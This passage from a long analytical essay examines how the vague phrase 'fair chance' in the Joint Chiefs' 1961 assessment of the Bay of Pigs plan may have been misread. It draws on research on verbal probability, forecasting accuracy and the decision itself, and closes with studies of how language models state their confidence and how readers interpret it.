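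Kent reserved "possible" for events that analysts could neither rule out nor put odds on, and he forbade modifying it with words such as "serious". A Cuban uprising, which Gray's officers listed as an unknown, would have fitted. Kent also wrote that when a customer demands an estimate analysts feel unable to make, they hedge it with ifs, never say how likely the ifs are, and hope the reader will keep them in mind. The February assessment has this structure, since the Chiefs made success depend on an uprising or follow-on forces and gave no odds for either.

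Some of Kent's supporters wanted the CIA to print the chart in its estimates, but it never did. Some colleagues laughed at the idea. Others, whom Kent called "poets" as opposed to "mathematicians", objected that he was forcing a bogus precision on ordinary language. Kent conceded their point that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word.

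His colleague David Wark tested how far readers agreed by collecting answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964). He counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 percent of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Good chance" passed, as both groups most often put it at 70 percent and 81 percent of each group came within ten points of that. "Probably not" also passed, with 20 percent as the most common answer. "Serious possibility" failed because only about half of each group came near its most common answer.

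Wark did not ask about "fair chance", but the policy officers he questioned, about three years after the invasion, are the closest we have to a sample of Kennedy's advisers. On 17 February, Bissell claimed that the brigade had "a good chance" of overthrowing Castro, which most of these officers would have taken to mean 60 to 80 percent. They also tended to put lower numbers on phrases than the analysts did, so the survey does not support the idea that officials habitually hear better odds than the writer intends.

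### What people hear in "fair chance"

Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked 188 people to put numbers on 41 words and phrases. A table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which compares people with language models, lists "fair chance" at 51 percent, from 188 answers. That figure almost certainly comes from Lichtenstein and Newman, because the number of answers matches. The table gives only averages, so it doesn't show how widely the answers varied.

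On this evidence, the average reader would have taken "fair chance" to mean an even chance, when Gray meant 30 percent. In the same table, the averages are 72 percent for "good chance", 47 for "fighting chance", 29 for "small chance" and 18 for "poor chance". The closest match to Gray's estimate is "small chance", the phrase his working group used in March for the reduced Trinidad plan. The average for "small chance" comes from only 27 answers, so the close match may be luck.

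More recently, Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Philip Tetlock co-founded, told professionals at a workshop about Kennedy's request to the Chiefs and asked them what probability "fair chance" conveyed. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* reports answers from 15 to 75 percent, with a median of 60. The poll was informal, and the company had a reason to pick a striking example because it was training these people to use numbers instead of words. Still, the range includes both Gray's reading and the one he attributed to Kennedy. Gray was wrong to expect most people to share his meaning, but some evidently do.

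The average might also be different for an invasion. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier research in which "a good chance" of being assaulted sounded more likely to most people than "a good chance" of rain. The number people attach to a phrase depends on how much they want the event, how serious it is and how often such things happen. A president might have taken "fair chance" to mean more than 51 percent if he wanted Castro gone, or less if he thought about how rarely 800 men defeat an army.

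One study from 1967 is not enough to establish what a phrase means. In *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022) combined 21 studies and found that the results for 29 of 35 expressions varied between studies by more than chance would explain. They left out "fair chance" because fewer than four of the studies had measured it.

Kent was startled to find that members of his board took "serious possibility" to mean anything from about 20 to 80 percent. The Good Judgment article cites a later survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, in which most answers for "real possibility" fell in the same range.

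### Words that lean toward success or failure

Two phrases can fit the same probability but draw attention to opposite outcomes, a property psychologists call directionality. Suppose a plan has a 30 percent chance of success. If an officer writes that there is "a chance" it will work, the natural next sentence gives reasons why it might. If he writes that success is "doubtful", the natural next sentence gives reasons why it might fail.

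The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen argued in a 1987 talk that phrases such as "a possibility" and "it is uncertain" convey more than a level of probability. In a lecture looking back on his work, Teigen (2025) describes telling people about a lottery with ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. He asked them to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win ..." with a number that seemed natural, and about 80 percent wrote $1,000. They also wrote $1,000 when he asked them to complete "it is almost impossible to win ...".

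The lottery and the odds of the top prize were the same in both questions. People accepted both descriptions because "possible" called attention to the prize and "almost impossible" to the difficulty of getting it. The demonstration shows that a speaker can choose between an encouraging and a discouraging phrase without saying anything false about the probability, but it doesn't measure how strongly such wording would affect a decision about a military plan. In a 2022 review, Teigen calls such implications surplus meanings, which listeners may draw whether or not the speaker intended them, so Gray could have encouraged his readers without wanting to.

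People can also read a negative phrase as more extreme than its positive counterpart. Lichtenstein and Newman's subjects put "quite likely" at 79 percent and "quite unlikely" at 11. If the phrases were exact opposites, the two figures would add up to 100. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) cites a similar gap in their results between "likely," at 72 percent, and "unlikely," at 18.

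In a footnote, Kent considered an important event with about a 30 percent chance and warned that calling it "improbable" would probably convey "a much more negative attitude than you intend". Gray's officers faced this problem in February 1961, when they had to describe similar odds. By Lichtenstein and Newman's averages, readers would have taken "unlikely to succeed" to mean a chance 12 percentage points below Gray's estimate, and "a fair chance" to mean one 21 points above it. "Unlikely" would have been closer, and readers would at least have understood that the plan was more likely to fail than succeed.

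A writer can also give the odds both for and against an event, as Gray did privately. Kent did this for "unlikely", giving the odds against first, in an example about whether Castro would try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters measure the error in a probability forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 percent scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it does not.

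One outcome says little about a forecaster, but the expected score shows what a given error costs on average. If the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that nobody can remove. The second is the penalty for being wrong about the chance, which grows with the square of the error. When the true chance is 30 percent, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 30 percent, 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent, and 0.37 for a forecast of 70 percent.

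If Gray's 30 percent was correct, a reader who took "fair chance" to mean 51 percent would have an expected score of about 0.25, almost the same as someone who knew nothing and said 50 percent. A reader who took it to mean 60 percent, the workshop's median reading, would have an expected score of 0.30 and would have done better to ignore the assessment and assume even odds.

### What rounding into words costs

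*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* is the largest test of whether people can make meaningful use of exact percentages when forecasting world politics. Friedman, Tetlock and their co-authors used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 volunteer forecasters answered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. On average, they made their forecasts 76 days before a question closed, close to the 73 days between the February assessment and the landing.

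The researchers scored the original percentages and then rounded them to imitate verbal categories. For a phrase such as "we believe", which means only that something is more likely than not, they divided the scale in half and replaced every forecast with 25 or 75 percent. For low, moderate and high confidence, they used three equal bands. They also tried seven equal bands and the seven unequal bands in the current American rules. *The Value of Precision* reports how much worse the average Brier scores became.

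| Forecasters | Current official words (7 unequal bands) | 7 equal bands | 3 bands | 2 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2 percent each year) | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding reduced the best forecasters' accuracy the most, because their fine distinctions were informative. Their average percentage losses are enormous, but a few questions with very confident forecasts can dominate such an average. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 2 percent chance and it does not happen. The score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25 percent worsens the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much, although both forecasts rated the event unlikely. At the median, rounding into two bands still made superforecasters'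 scores 142 percent worse.

Most people lose very little accuracy when they give odds in the official words instead of numbers. The average loss, 0.7 percent, is statistically reliable but would hardly justify rewriting every intelligence report. The case against cruder expressions, such as confidence levels, is stronger.

These losses also leave out the mistake that Gray described, because the researchers assumed that a reader knows which range a phrase covers and takes its midpoint. Under that assumption, even the crudest scale would have turned Gray's 30 percent into 25 and raised the expected score only from 0.21 to about 0.213. The average reading of "fair chance" added roughly eighteen times as much error. The February assessment most needed a phrase whose meaning its readers shared, and a percentage is one way to get that.

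### The official table and its readers

Complaints about vague estimates continued long after Kent. In June 1973 Andrew Marshall, who oversaw intelligence questions for the National Security Council, wrote to the heads of the main agencies that their methods of conveying uncertainty were, in his view, "unsatisfactory". A history in the CIA's journal quotes his memorandum and records that the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with numerical probabilities in 1976.

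The current rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose 2015 version ties fourteen terms to seven ranges.

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

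"Fair chance" is not on the list. An analyst who shared Gray's opinion today would have to call success "unlikely" or "improbable." Either word would prevent the worst misreading, but both cover a wide range, from 20 to 45 percent. If a president required at least a 35 percent chance of success, he could not tell from either word whether the plan met that requirement.

Analysts do not always use the terms, even when they print the table. In January 2017, the intelligence agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the American presidential election that included a guide to all fourteen expressions, but Friedman and his co-authors point out that none of them appears in the key judgments. The agencies gave levels of confidence instead. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had moderate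 confidence. Confidence is supposed to describe the quality of the evidence, so a reader could not tell how probable any of the agencies thought the claim was.

Readers who have not studied a table defining probability phrases often interpret them differently. For *CAPphrase* (2026), Kucharski collected answers from more than 5,000 people who assigned numbers to 19 phrases in an online quiz. British intelligence officials define "realistic possibility" as a 40 to 50 percent chance, but Kucharski reported in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that answers varied more for that phrase than for any other in the quiz.

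The quiz also casts doubt on some of the finer official distinctions. The British table puts "remote chance" at 5 percent or less and "highly unlikely" at 10 to 20 percent. *Tidy Tuesday* (2026), an analysis of the same answers, gives a median of 5 percent for both, so at least half of the participants placed "highly unlikely" below its official range. They had chosen to take part and were giving their own sense of the words, so the results do not show how they would read a report with the table beside it. But a president who hears an estimate in a briefing, as Kennedy did from Bissell, will seldom have the table in front of him. Putting the number next to the word, as in "unlikely (about 30 percent)," removes the need for a table.

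### Whether numbers claim too much

Critics of percentages mainly object that they make a guess look like a measurement. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the American government's joint estimates, said in 2007 that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, a former intelligence official, asked in a standard textbook what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from the analyst's greater conviction. Others fear that numbers encourage overconfidence. If so, vague words might help by hiding claims that are too extreme.

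Friedman and his co-authors reply that the finer distinctions do carry information, because rounding them away consistently made the forecasts worse. On 42 percent of the questions, forecasters made reliable use of more than seven categories. They did not need to be Kent's mathematicians to do this. Once the researchers allowed for overall forecasting skill, education and numeracy predicted almost none of the differences between people, while an hour's training in probability and working in a team both helped.

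The critics are partly right about extreme forecasts. When ordinary forecasters gave chances below about 14 percent or above 86 percent, rounding slightly improved the typical score, which suggests that some of them were too sure. Gray's figure was less extreme. For forecasts between 29 and 42 percent, rounding to the middle of that range made scores about 2 percent worse on average.

Lowenthal's example is also a fair argument against relying on small differences between percentages. If the true chance is 60 percent, saying 70 adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score, which nobody could detect from a single forecast. But Gray and his readers may have been 20 or 30 points apart. Gray could have avoided false precision by writing "about 30 percent, give or take 10" and explaining that the figure rested on one briefing and a guess about Cuban opinion. Mellers and colleagues describe the principle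 that forecasters should be as precise as they can justify and no more, which would allow such an estimate.

The tournament's organizers wrote each question so that anyone could tell afterward whether the event had happened. They could have asked whether the brigade would still hold its beachhead after fourteen days, but "ultimate success" would have been too vague. If Gray had put 30 percent in front of those two words, Kennedy would have known how doubtful Gray was without knowing which outcome he meant.

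## Whether a clearer estimate would have stopped the invasion

General Gray thought the misreading of "fair" was one of the project's key misunderstandings, and several writers on forecasting have since told the story as a warning about vague words. Readers could draw the stronger conclusion that Kennedy would have called off the invasion if the Joint Chiefs had written "30 percent".

A clearer estimate would have stopped the invasion only if Kennedy believed the plan's chances were clearly better than 30 percent and required better odds than that before he would act. He must also have been willing to cancel the landing, rather than alter it, once he knew the odds were too low.

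Little in the record shows what odds he had in mind. According to the Taylor group's report, published by the State Department, senior officials recognized the operation as "marginal and risky" when Kennedy approved it. After the defeat, these officials had a reason to tell investigators that they had seen the danger. But if the description is roughly right, they did not think anyone had promised them good odds.

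Kennedy also had a percentage from Admiral Burke, who in March gave the Zapata plan a 50 percent chance of success. That figure was newer than the February assessment and applied to the beach where the invasion took place. If the Chiefs had already put Trinidad at 30 percent, someone might have asked Burke how a plan the Chiefs ranked lower could have better odds. The question could have started a useful argument, or Kennedy could have trusted the newer number.

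### The odds Kennedy needed

Whether 30 percent was too low depends on how Kennedy valued the gain from success, *G*, and the loss from failure, *L*, both compared with cancelling. If the probability of success is *p*, the average result of going ahead is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only when *p* is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is a third of the gain, this threshold is 25 percent, and a 30 percent chance is good enough. If the loss is twice the gain, the threshold is 67 percent, and even the 51 percent that the average reader takes "fair chance" to mean is too low.

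A misread estimate changes a decision only when the lowest chance of success the decision-maker will accept lies between the chance the writer meant and the chance the reader heard. If Gray meant 30 percent and Kennedy heard 51, Kennedy would have gone ahead on either reading if his threshold was below 30 percent, and should have cancelled on either if it was above 51.

Kennedy was willing to accept lower odds of success partly because he believed a beaten brigade could turn to guerrilla warfare. The Taylor group found that officials had heard many times that the Zapata area was guerrilla territory, and that, with this fallback in mind, they thought a sudden or disastrous defeat "most improbable".

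The other was that cancelling the invasion and disbanding the brigade would anger the exiles and look like giving up on removing Castro. Adolf Berle, the adviser on Latin America, passed on a more alarming claim to Rusk in a memorandum of 14 February, which the Amark Foundation quotes. A CIA paper suggested that dismantling the operation "may mean explosions in three or four countries in Central America". Berle added "If it is accurate", and the CIA had a motive to make the alternative look bad because it wanted the invasion to go ahead.

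The cost of disbanding can be added to the formula by measuring gains and losses from a different starting point, a world in which the brigade had never existed. Call the cost of disbanding *D*. Compared with cancelling, success now gains *G* + *D*, and failure loses only *L* − *D*, because Kennedy would have paid *D* in any case. The threshold becomes

(*L* − *D*)/(*G* + *L*).

Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 100, total defeat −100, disbanding the brigade −20, and defeat with a workable retreat to the mountains −50.

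| What the president believes | Threshold | Is 30% enough? | Is 51% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retreat, and disbanding costs nothing | 50% | No | Yes |
| No retreat, but disbanding is costly | 40% | No | Yes |
| A retreat is possible, and disbanding costs nothing | 33% | No | Yes |
| A retreat is possible, and disbanding is costly | 20% | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, which is closest to what Kennedy had heard, the word "fair" makes no difference to the decision. But this result depends on the invented values. If a total defeat were counted as a loss of 200 instead of 100, the threshold in that row would be 40 percent, and the misreading would change the decision. Nobody recorded how Kennedy valued these outcomes, so the formula can't show what he would have done.

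It does show that the president's mistake about the retreat could have mattered as much as the word "fair." When disbanding would do a lot of harm, believing in the retreat lowers the threshold in the table from 40 to 20 percent. Hearing "fair chance" as 51 percent instead of 30 raises the odds by about the same amount. If someone had corrected only the odds, he would still have been in the last row and willing to go ahead, but correcting both mistakes would have given him a reason to stop.

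### The warnings he received

Kennedy got at least one pessimistic reading of the Chiefs' assessment, in a paper by Thomas Mann that Bundy sent him on 18 February. In *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs (Mann)*, Mann quoted the Chiefs' statement that ultimate success would depend on "a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces". He wrote that Cubans were unlikely to rise promptly on the scale needed to stop Castro from overwhelming the brigade. He thought it "possible, even probable" that the United States would have to choose between abandoning the men, supplying them indefinitely as guerrillas, and intervening openly.

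Two weeks after the assessment, Kennedy had in writing both the condition that Bissell seems to have left out of his oral summary and a judgment that Cubans would probably not meet it. According to Bundy, he already leaned toward Mann's view. Yet he asked for a less conspicuous plan rather than canceling the operation, and in March he asked again. This is the best evidence of how he would have responded to a blunter estimate from the Chiefs, and it suggests that he would have told the planners to find a better plan.

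Mann's paper also reports that an unnamed officer on the Joint Staff had estimated "at least a 10% chance" that the operation would require American forces, unless Washington was prepared to abandon the brigade. Gray's odds gave the plan a 70 percent chance of failure. The two estimates are compatible if the officer expected most beaten invaders to reach the mountains, and "at least" leaves room for any higher figure. But most readers would take "at least 10%" to mean about 10% and conclude that an American rescue was unlikely, so a percentage can mislead as badly as a phrase when nobody explains what would have to happen before American forces were needed.

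Other opponents argued mainly that the invasion would be wrong or would damage the country's standing. Schlesinger followed his February memorandum with one in March and two in April. J. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the only member of Congress who knew of the plan, gave Kennedy a memorandum dated 29 March and spoke against the landing in front of the president's advisers on 4 April. Chester Bowles, the under secretary of state, wrote to Rusk on 31 March. He called the proposal "profoundly disturbing" and thought that a covert operation of this kind served the national interest poorly (*Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)*, 1961). His memorandum never reached Kennedy, according to *Ships in the Night* (Gleijeses, 1995), a history of the decision based on documents and interviews.

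None of these men could speak with military authority. Kennedy could accept Fulbright's moral objections and still think a quick success would outweigh them. A low figure for the odds of success, signed by the Joint Chiefs, would have been harder to dismiss, especially for Kennedy, who later complained that he had assumed soldiers had some secret skill.

### What the Taylor group blamed

None of the ten conclusions the Taylor group listed in June 1961 concerns the wording of the February assessment. This is weak evidence that the wording was harmless, because Burke, one of the group's four members, had little reason to draw attention to a paper that he and the other Chiefs had approved. Gray testified, but the odds may never have come up.

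The group did criticize how the Chiefs advised on the later plan, Zapata. It found that by going along with the plan, they gave others the impression that they approved of it. They reviewed each change separately instead of judging the whole plan, and because they relied on oral briefings, individual Chiefs had different ideas of what it contained. A Chief who misunderstood the plan could not have given sound odds for it, whether in words or numbers.

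The group pointed to time pressure to explain why so many officials approved such a marginal operation. The officials saw the brigade as a "waning asset" that they had to use before Castro grew stronger and the exiles drifted away. They also disliked what disbanding it would imply. These reasons would have applied equally if the Chiefs had written "30 percent". They may even have made poor odds easier to accept, since a chance that will soon disappear can seem better than none.

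The investigators disagreed about the odds even after the battle. Their report states that the "ultimate success of such a small landing force" would have been very unlikely even if the brigade had controlled the air and kept its ammunition. Burke and Dulles dissented in a footnote. They thought that with air cover and ammunition the men could have held out much longer, and that a local success might have set off "a chain reaction of success throughout Cuba". Both were defending their own earlier judgment, Dulles as head of the agency that ran the invasion. But both had also advised Kennedy. If Gray's 30 percent estimate had reached the White House in February, Dulles would very probably have disputed it, and Kennedy would have had to choose between an experienced CIA director and a brigadier general's one-day estimate.

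The group also faulted the operation's leaders for failing to explain to the president, "with proper force", what would probably happen if he cancelled the dawn air strikes. A clear estimate might have made more difference that evening than in February. If Bissell had told Rusk, to use invented figures, that the landing had a 40 percent chance of success with the strikes and a 5 percent chance without them, Rusk and Kennedy would have had a strong reason to restore the strikes or recall the ships. Bissell and Cabell could have offered such an estimate when Rusk invited them to telephone the president.

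### Different assumptions about an American rescue

Gleijeses argues that the CIA and the White House approved the invasion while "speaking in utterly different tongues". Kennedy's people believed that a defeated brigade would disappear into the countryside. The CIA's leaders said the same but privately assumed that Kennedy would send in American forces rather than let the invasion fail.

Dulles recalled in handwritten notes, which Gleijeses cites from another historian's work, that the planners had not objected to restrictions they thought unwise because they felt that in a real crisis "any action required for success would be authorized". Bissell told Gleijeses much the same decades later. Both men were looking back, but their accounts are easier to believe because they reflect poorly on the men themselves. Tracy Barnes also wrote in January 1961, before the invasion, that everyone agreed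 to take all steps necessary for success, which supports their accounts.

The White House had some warning of this way of thinking. On 31 March Schlesinger sent Kennedy the impressions of a journalist, Howard Handleman, who had talked to the exiles. When Handleman asked how they would beat Castro's much larger forces, they spoke of uprisings and defections. But he thought they really believed that events would compel the United States to send in the Marines.

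In *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair*, the CIA historian Warner (1998) compares the inspector general's report with the CIA's rebuttal and supports Gleijeses. He adds that Bissell probably expected a CIA-sponsored assassin to kill Castro before the landing. Officers working on the invasion did not know of the assassination plots. If Warner is right, Bissell, who presented the odds to Kennedy, was counting on two things that the Joint Staff had left out of its estimate.

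Gray's figure would have meant different things to the two sides. Assume that the brigade had a 30 percent chance on its own, that American troops would be certain to succeed, and that *r* is the probability that Kennedy would send them if the brigade was losing. The overall chance of removing Castro is

0.3 + 0.7*r*.

Kennedy meant to keep American forces out, so for him *r*, the chance that they would intervene if the brigade was failing, was close to zero, and the invasion's chance of success was about 30 percent. For a CIA officer who put *r* at 80 percent, the chance of success was 86 percent. The two men could have agreed completely about the brigade and still disagreed about whether the invasion was a good bet, without realizing that they had different expectations about American intervention.

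A percentage in the February assessment would have exposed this disagreement only if the Chiefs had also stated its conditions. For example, they could have written that the plan had a 30 percent chance of success if no American forces took part under any circumstances. Bissell would then have had to accept those terms or say openly that he expected a rescue. Gleijeses's account therefore weakens the case against the word "fair" and supports stating the assumptions behind an estimate.

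### Groupthink and its critics

In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis looked for the cause in how Kennedy's advisers behaved toward one another. Groupthink, as he defined it, occurs when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising alternatives realistically. They keep doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and protect the leader from unwelcome information.

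Much of what Janis describes did happen. Kennedy let the CIA's representatives answer each doubt as it came up, instead of asking whether anyone else shared it. After Fulbright's speech, he moved on without inviting the others to respond. When he polled the advisers at the most important meeting, he didn't call on Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, took Schlesinger aside at a party, told him the president had made up his mind, and said, "Don't push it any further." Rusk failed to pass on the objections of Bowles and two other officials. Schlesinger later recalled "a curious atmosphere of assumed consensus".

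A vague phrase like "a fair chance" helps preserve such an atmosphere. But Janis also argues that these groups explain away warnings that might make them reconsider. If he is right, the advisers might have treated an estimate of 30 percent as the usual caution of military staff and gone ahead with the invasion.

Critics have questioned how well groupthink explains the decision to invade. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of the research, notes that few studies of historical cases test the theory. The review also lists the Bay of Pigs among the fiascoes from which Janis developed the idea, so the invasion can illustrate the theory but can't independently confirm it. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) proposes instead that a "runaway norm" drove both Kennedy's advisers and Richard Nixon's.

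Kennedy's advisers were also an unlikely example of a close-knit group. Janis thought the danger of groupthink grew with a group's friendliness and team spirit, but Gleijeses quotes Rusk's recollection that many of the advisers "were strangers to each other and to President Kennedy as well". New colleagues may keep quiet because they don't know how much disagreement the president will tolerate, which is a different problem from excessive loyalty. Gleijeses still concedes that there was some groupthink.

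Janis goes too far when he writes that none of the advisers questioned the CIA about its assumptions. Officials asked on 7 February how likely an uprising was, and Mann told Rusk in writing that a prompt uprising was unlikely. Documents released since Janis wrote suggest that Kennedy judged his choices mainly by their political consequences. He feared both open American involvement and looking weaker on Castro than Eisenhower. A small, deniable landing seemed to reduce both risks, so he could have preferred it to either alternative even without pressure to conform.

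### Whether numbers make officials more cautious

Experiments offer some evidence of how a percentage might have affected the decision to invade. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested a common fear that numbers make guesses look scientific and so encourage people to take risks. They gave 208 officials at the National War College, most of them military officers, three invented proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to a local army. Some read the chances in words such as "likely", and others read the equivalent percentages. All rated their support on a seven-point scale.

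The officials were no more willing to support the proposals when they read percentages instead of words. Across all the proposals, their average support was 0.10 points lower with percentages, a difference small enough to be chance. Percentages had a clear effect on a second group of 199 officials, who considered only the hostage rescue. Average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while support for waiting to gather more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among 1,458 members of the public who read the same kinds of proposals, percentages lowered support by 0.45 points.

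The effect was largest when the odds were middling. The public's support fell by 0.75 points for those proposals, 0.39 for the pessimistic versions and 0.16 for the optimistic ones. Numbers seem to matter less when a plan is obviously good or bad. "A fair chance" describes middling odds, for which a percentage would be most likely to change minds.

Friedman and colleagues do not know why numbers made people more cautious, but the hostage rescue suggests one possible reason. Some readers learned that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound, and that if they were there, soldiers were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Together, those phrases make the raid sound promising. The other readers saw 65 percent and 80 percent, which they could multiply to get 52 percent, little better than a coin toss. The February assessment had a longer chain of such judgments but gave its readers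 no probabilities to multiply.

The experiments can't show that Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion. Even with percentages, the second group's average of 4.52 was above the middle of the scale, so these officials were less enthusiastic about the raid but not opposed to it. They also had no exile brigade to disband if they rejected it. They were more willing to wait, which would have been difficult in 1961 because the CIA was warning that the brigade would not stay together beyond early April. But the test may understate how much a number could have helped Kennedy, because its verbal estimates came from an ordered list of seven terms printed with each proposal, which left less room for misunderstanding than "fair chance" did.

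A second experiment gives a reason for caution about requiring numbers from everyone. When the War College officials made their own estimates on 35 questions about world affairs, those who used percentages had average error scores 14 percent worse than those who used words, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. Among the better half of the estimators, there was no significant difference between the two groups. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their estimates.

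In 1961 the CIA's planners had no such training, and they privately rated the chance of holding the landing area as "very high". If Kennedy had asked every agency for a percentage, he might have received 30 percent from Gray and 90 percent from the planners, which would at least have shown him that the Pentagon and the CIA disagreed.

### How much to blame the phrase

The best argument for blaming "fair chance" is that a percentage would have been harder to raise as others repeated the estimate. Bissell could call the odds "good" nine days after reporting them as "fair" without seeming to contradict anyone, but he could hardly have changed 30 percent to 60 without explaining why. If Trinidad had been given a percentage, someone would also have been more likely to ask how far the odds had fallen below 30 percent when the Chiefs ranked Zapata lower, or when their inspectors put the odds against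 surprise at 85 to 15.

This makes the wording a plausible contributing cause, but it is much harder to show that the invasion would not have happened without it. Kennedy had already read Mann's prediction that the uprising would probably not come in time, and he went on revising the plan. Changing "fair chance" to "30 percent" would not have changed the fact that he wrongly believed the brigade could retreat, expected trouble if he disbanded it, and took advice from men who assumed he would rescue it.

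A clear figure in February would most likely have led to another delay and another redesign. Kennedy might have cancelled the invasion if the Chiefs had then given the redesigned plan a lower figure. But they would have had to estimate the final plan's chances on the assumption that the brigade could neither retreat to the mountains nor expect American help, and as a body they never gave him that estimate in any form.

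## How AI systems state odds and how people read them

Gray's estimate of the Trinidad plan existed in three versions: his private figure of 30 percent, the "fair chance" in the paper, and whatever Kennedy's advisers took those words to mean. Similar differences can arise with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model may give an answer only slightly more probability than the alternatives but state it confidently, and the reader may be even more certain of it than the wording suggests. Nobody can now question Kennedy's advisers, but researchers can run a model repeatedly and ask its readers what they understood.

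### Measuring the three probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible token before choosing each one. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" show how strongly the model favors each answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured models' internal confidence this way. For questions with short written answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

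AI companies often don't release token probabilities, so outside researchers estimate a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question many times. If seven of ten new answers are consistent with the original answer, they treat the model's internal confidence as 70 percent.

The stated probability is easy to record when the model gives a number. When it gives a phrase, researchers look up the average number people attach to that phrase, or have a second model rate how decisive the sentence sounds. To find the inferred probability, Steyvers and colleagues showed people the model's answer and explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

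Suppose a model writes, "The ship almost certainly left from Havana. It sailed on Tuesday." In ten new runs, six answers agree on Havana and nine agree on Tuesday. People take "almost certain" to mean about 92 percent, and the second sentence contains no hedge, so it counts as 100 percent. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives a formula for how well the wording matches the model's internal confidence:

score = 1 − average of |stated − internal|.

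The gaps are 0.32 for Havana and 0.10 for Tuesday, which average 0.21, so the score is 1 − 0.21 = 0.79. Averaging makes the score look respectable despite a serious overstatement about the port. A reader who then puts the chance of Havana at 95 percent infers a probability 35 points above the internal one.

Researchers need to take more care with repeated runs when the question is a forecast. A model that gives an invasion a 30 percent chance of success should answer "no" every time someone asks whether it will succeed, because failure is more likely. Ten identical answers would show that the model is consistent, not that failure is certain. Researchers have to ask for a percentage in each run and see how much the percentages vary. Most of the experiments below used questions that already had answers, so they measured confidence that an answer was right rather than the odds of a future event.

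### Which numbers models attach to words

Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, found that language models of the time struggled to match phrases such as "highly likely" to the probabilities people assign to those phrases, although extra training helped a great deal.

Newer models come much closer. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of eleven expressions conveys, repeating each question ten times. They compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about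 51 percent for the models and 37 percent for people.

Apart from those three fixed points, the models' numbers were mostly a little higher than people's, so readers will tend to infer lower odds than the model assigns to a word, the reverse of what Gray described. If a model writes "unlikely" for an event it puts at 25 percent, a reader may take it to mean 18 percent. The gap seemed about two percentage points larger for negative words, but with only 19 models this could be chance.

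Petridis and his co-authors also tested whether each model used words consistently. They gave the model a number and asked for a matching word, then gave it that word in a separate query and asked for a number. The second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50 would have produced an average error of 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse.

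Gray would have passed this test, because he would have read his own "fair" as 30 percent. The test can detect a writer who uses words inconsistently, but not one who consistently gives them a meaning readers don't share. The comparison with human averages is the better check for the 1961 problem, but Petridis and colleagues did not include "fair chance" among their eleven expressions.

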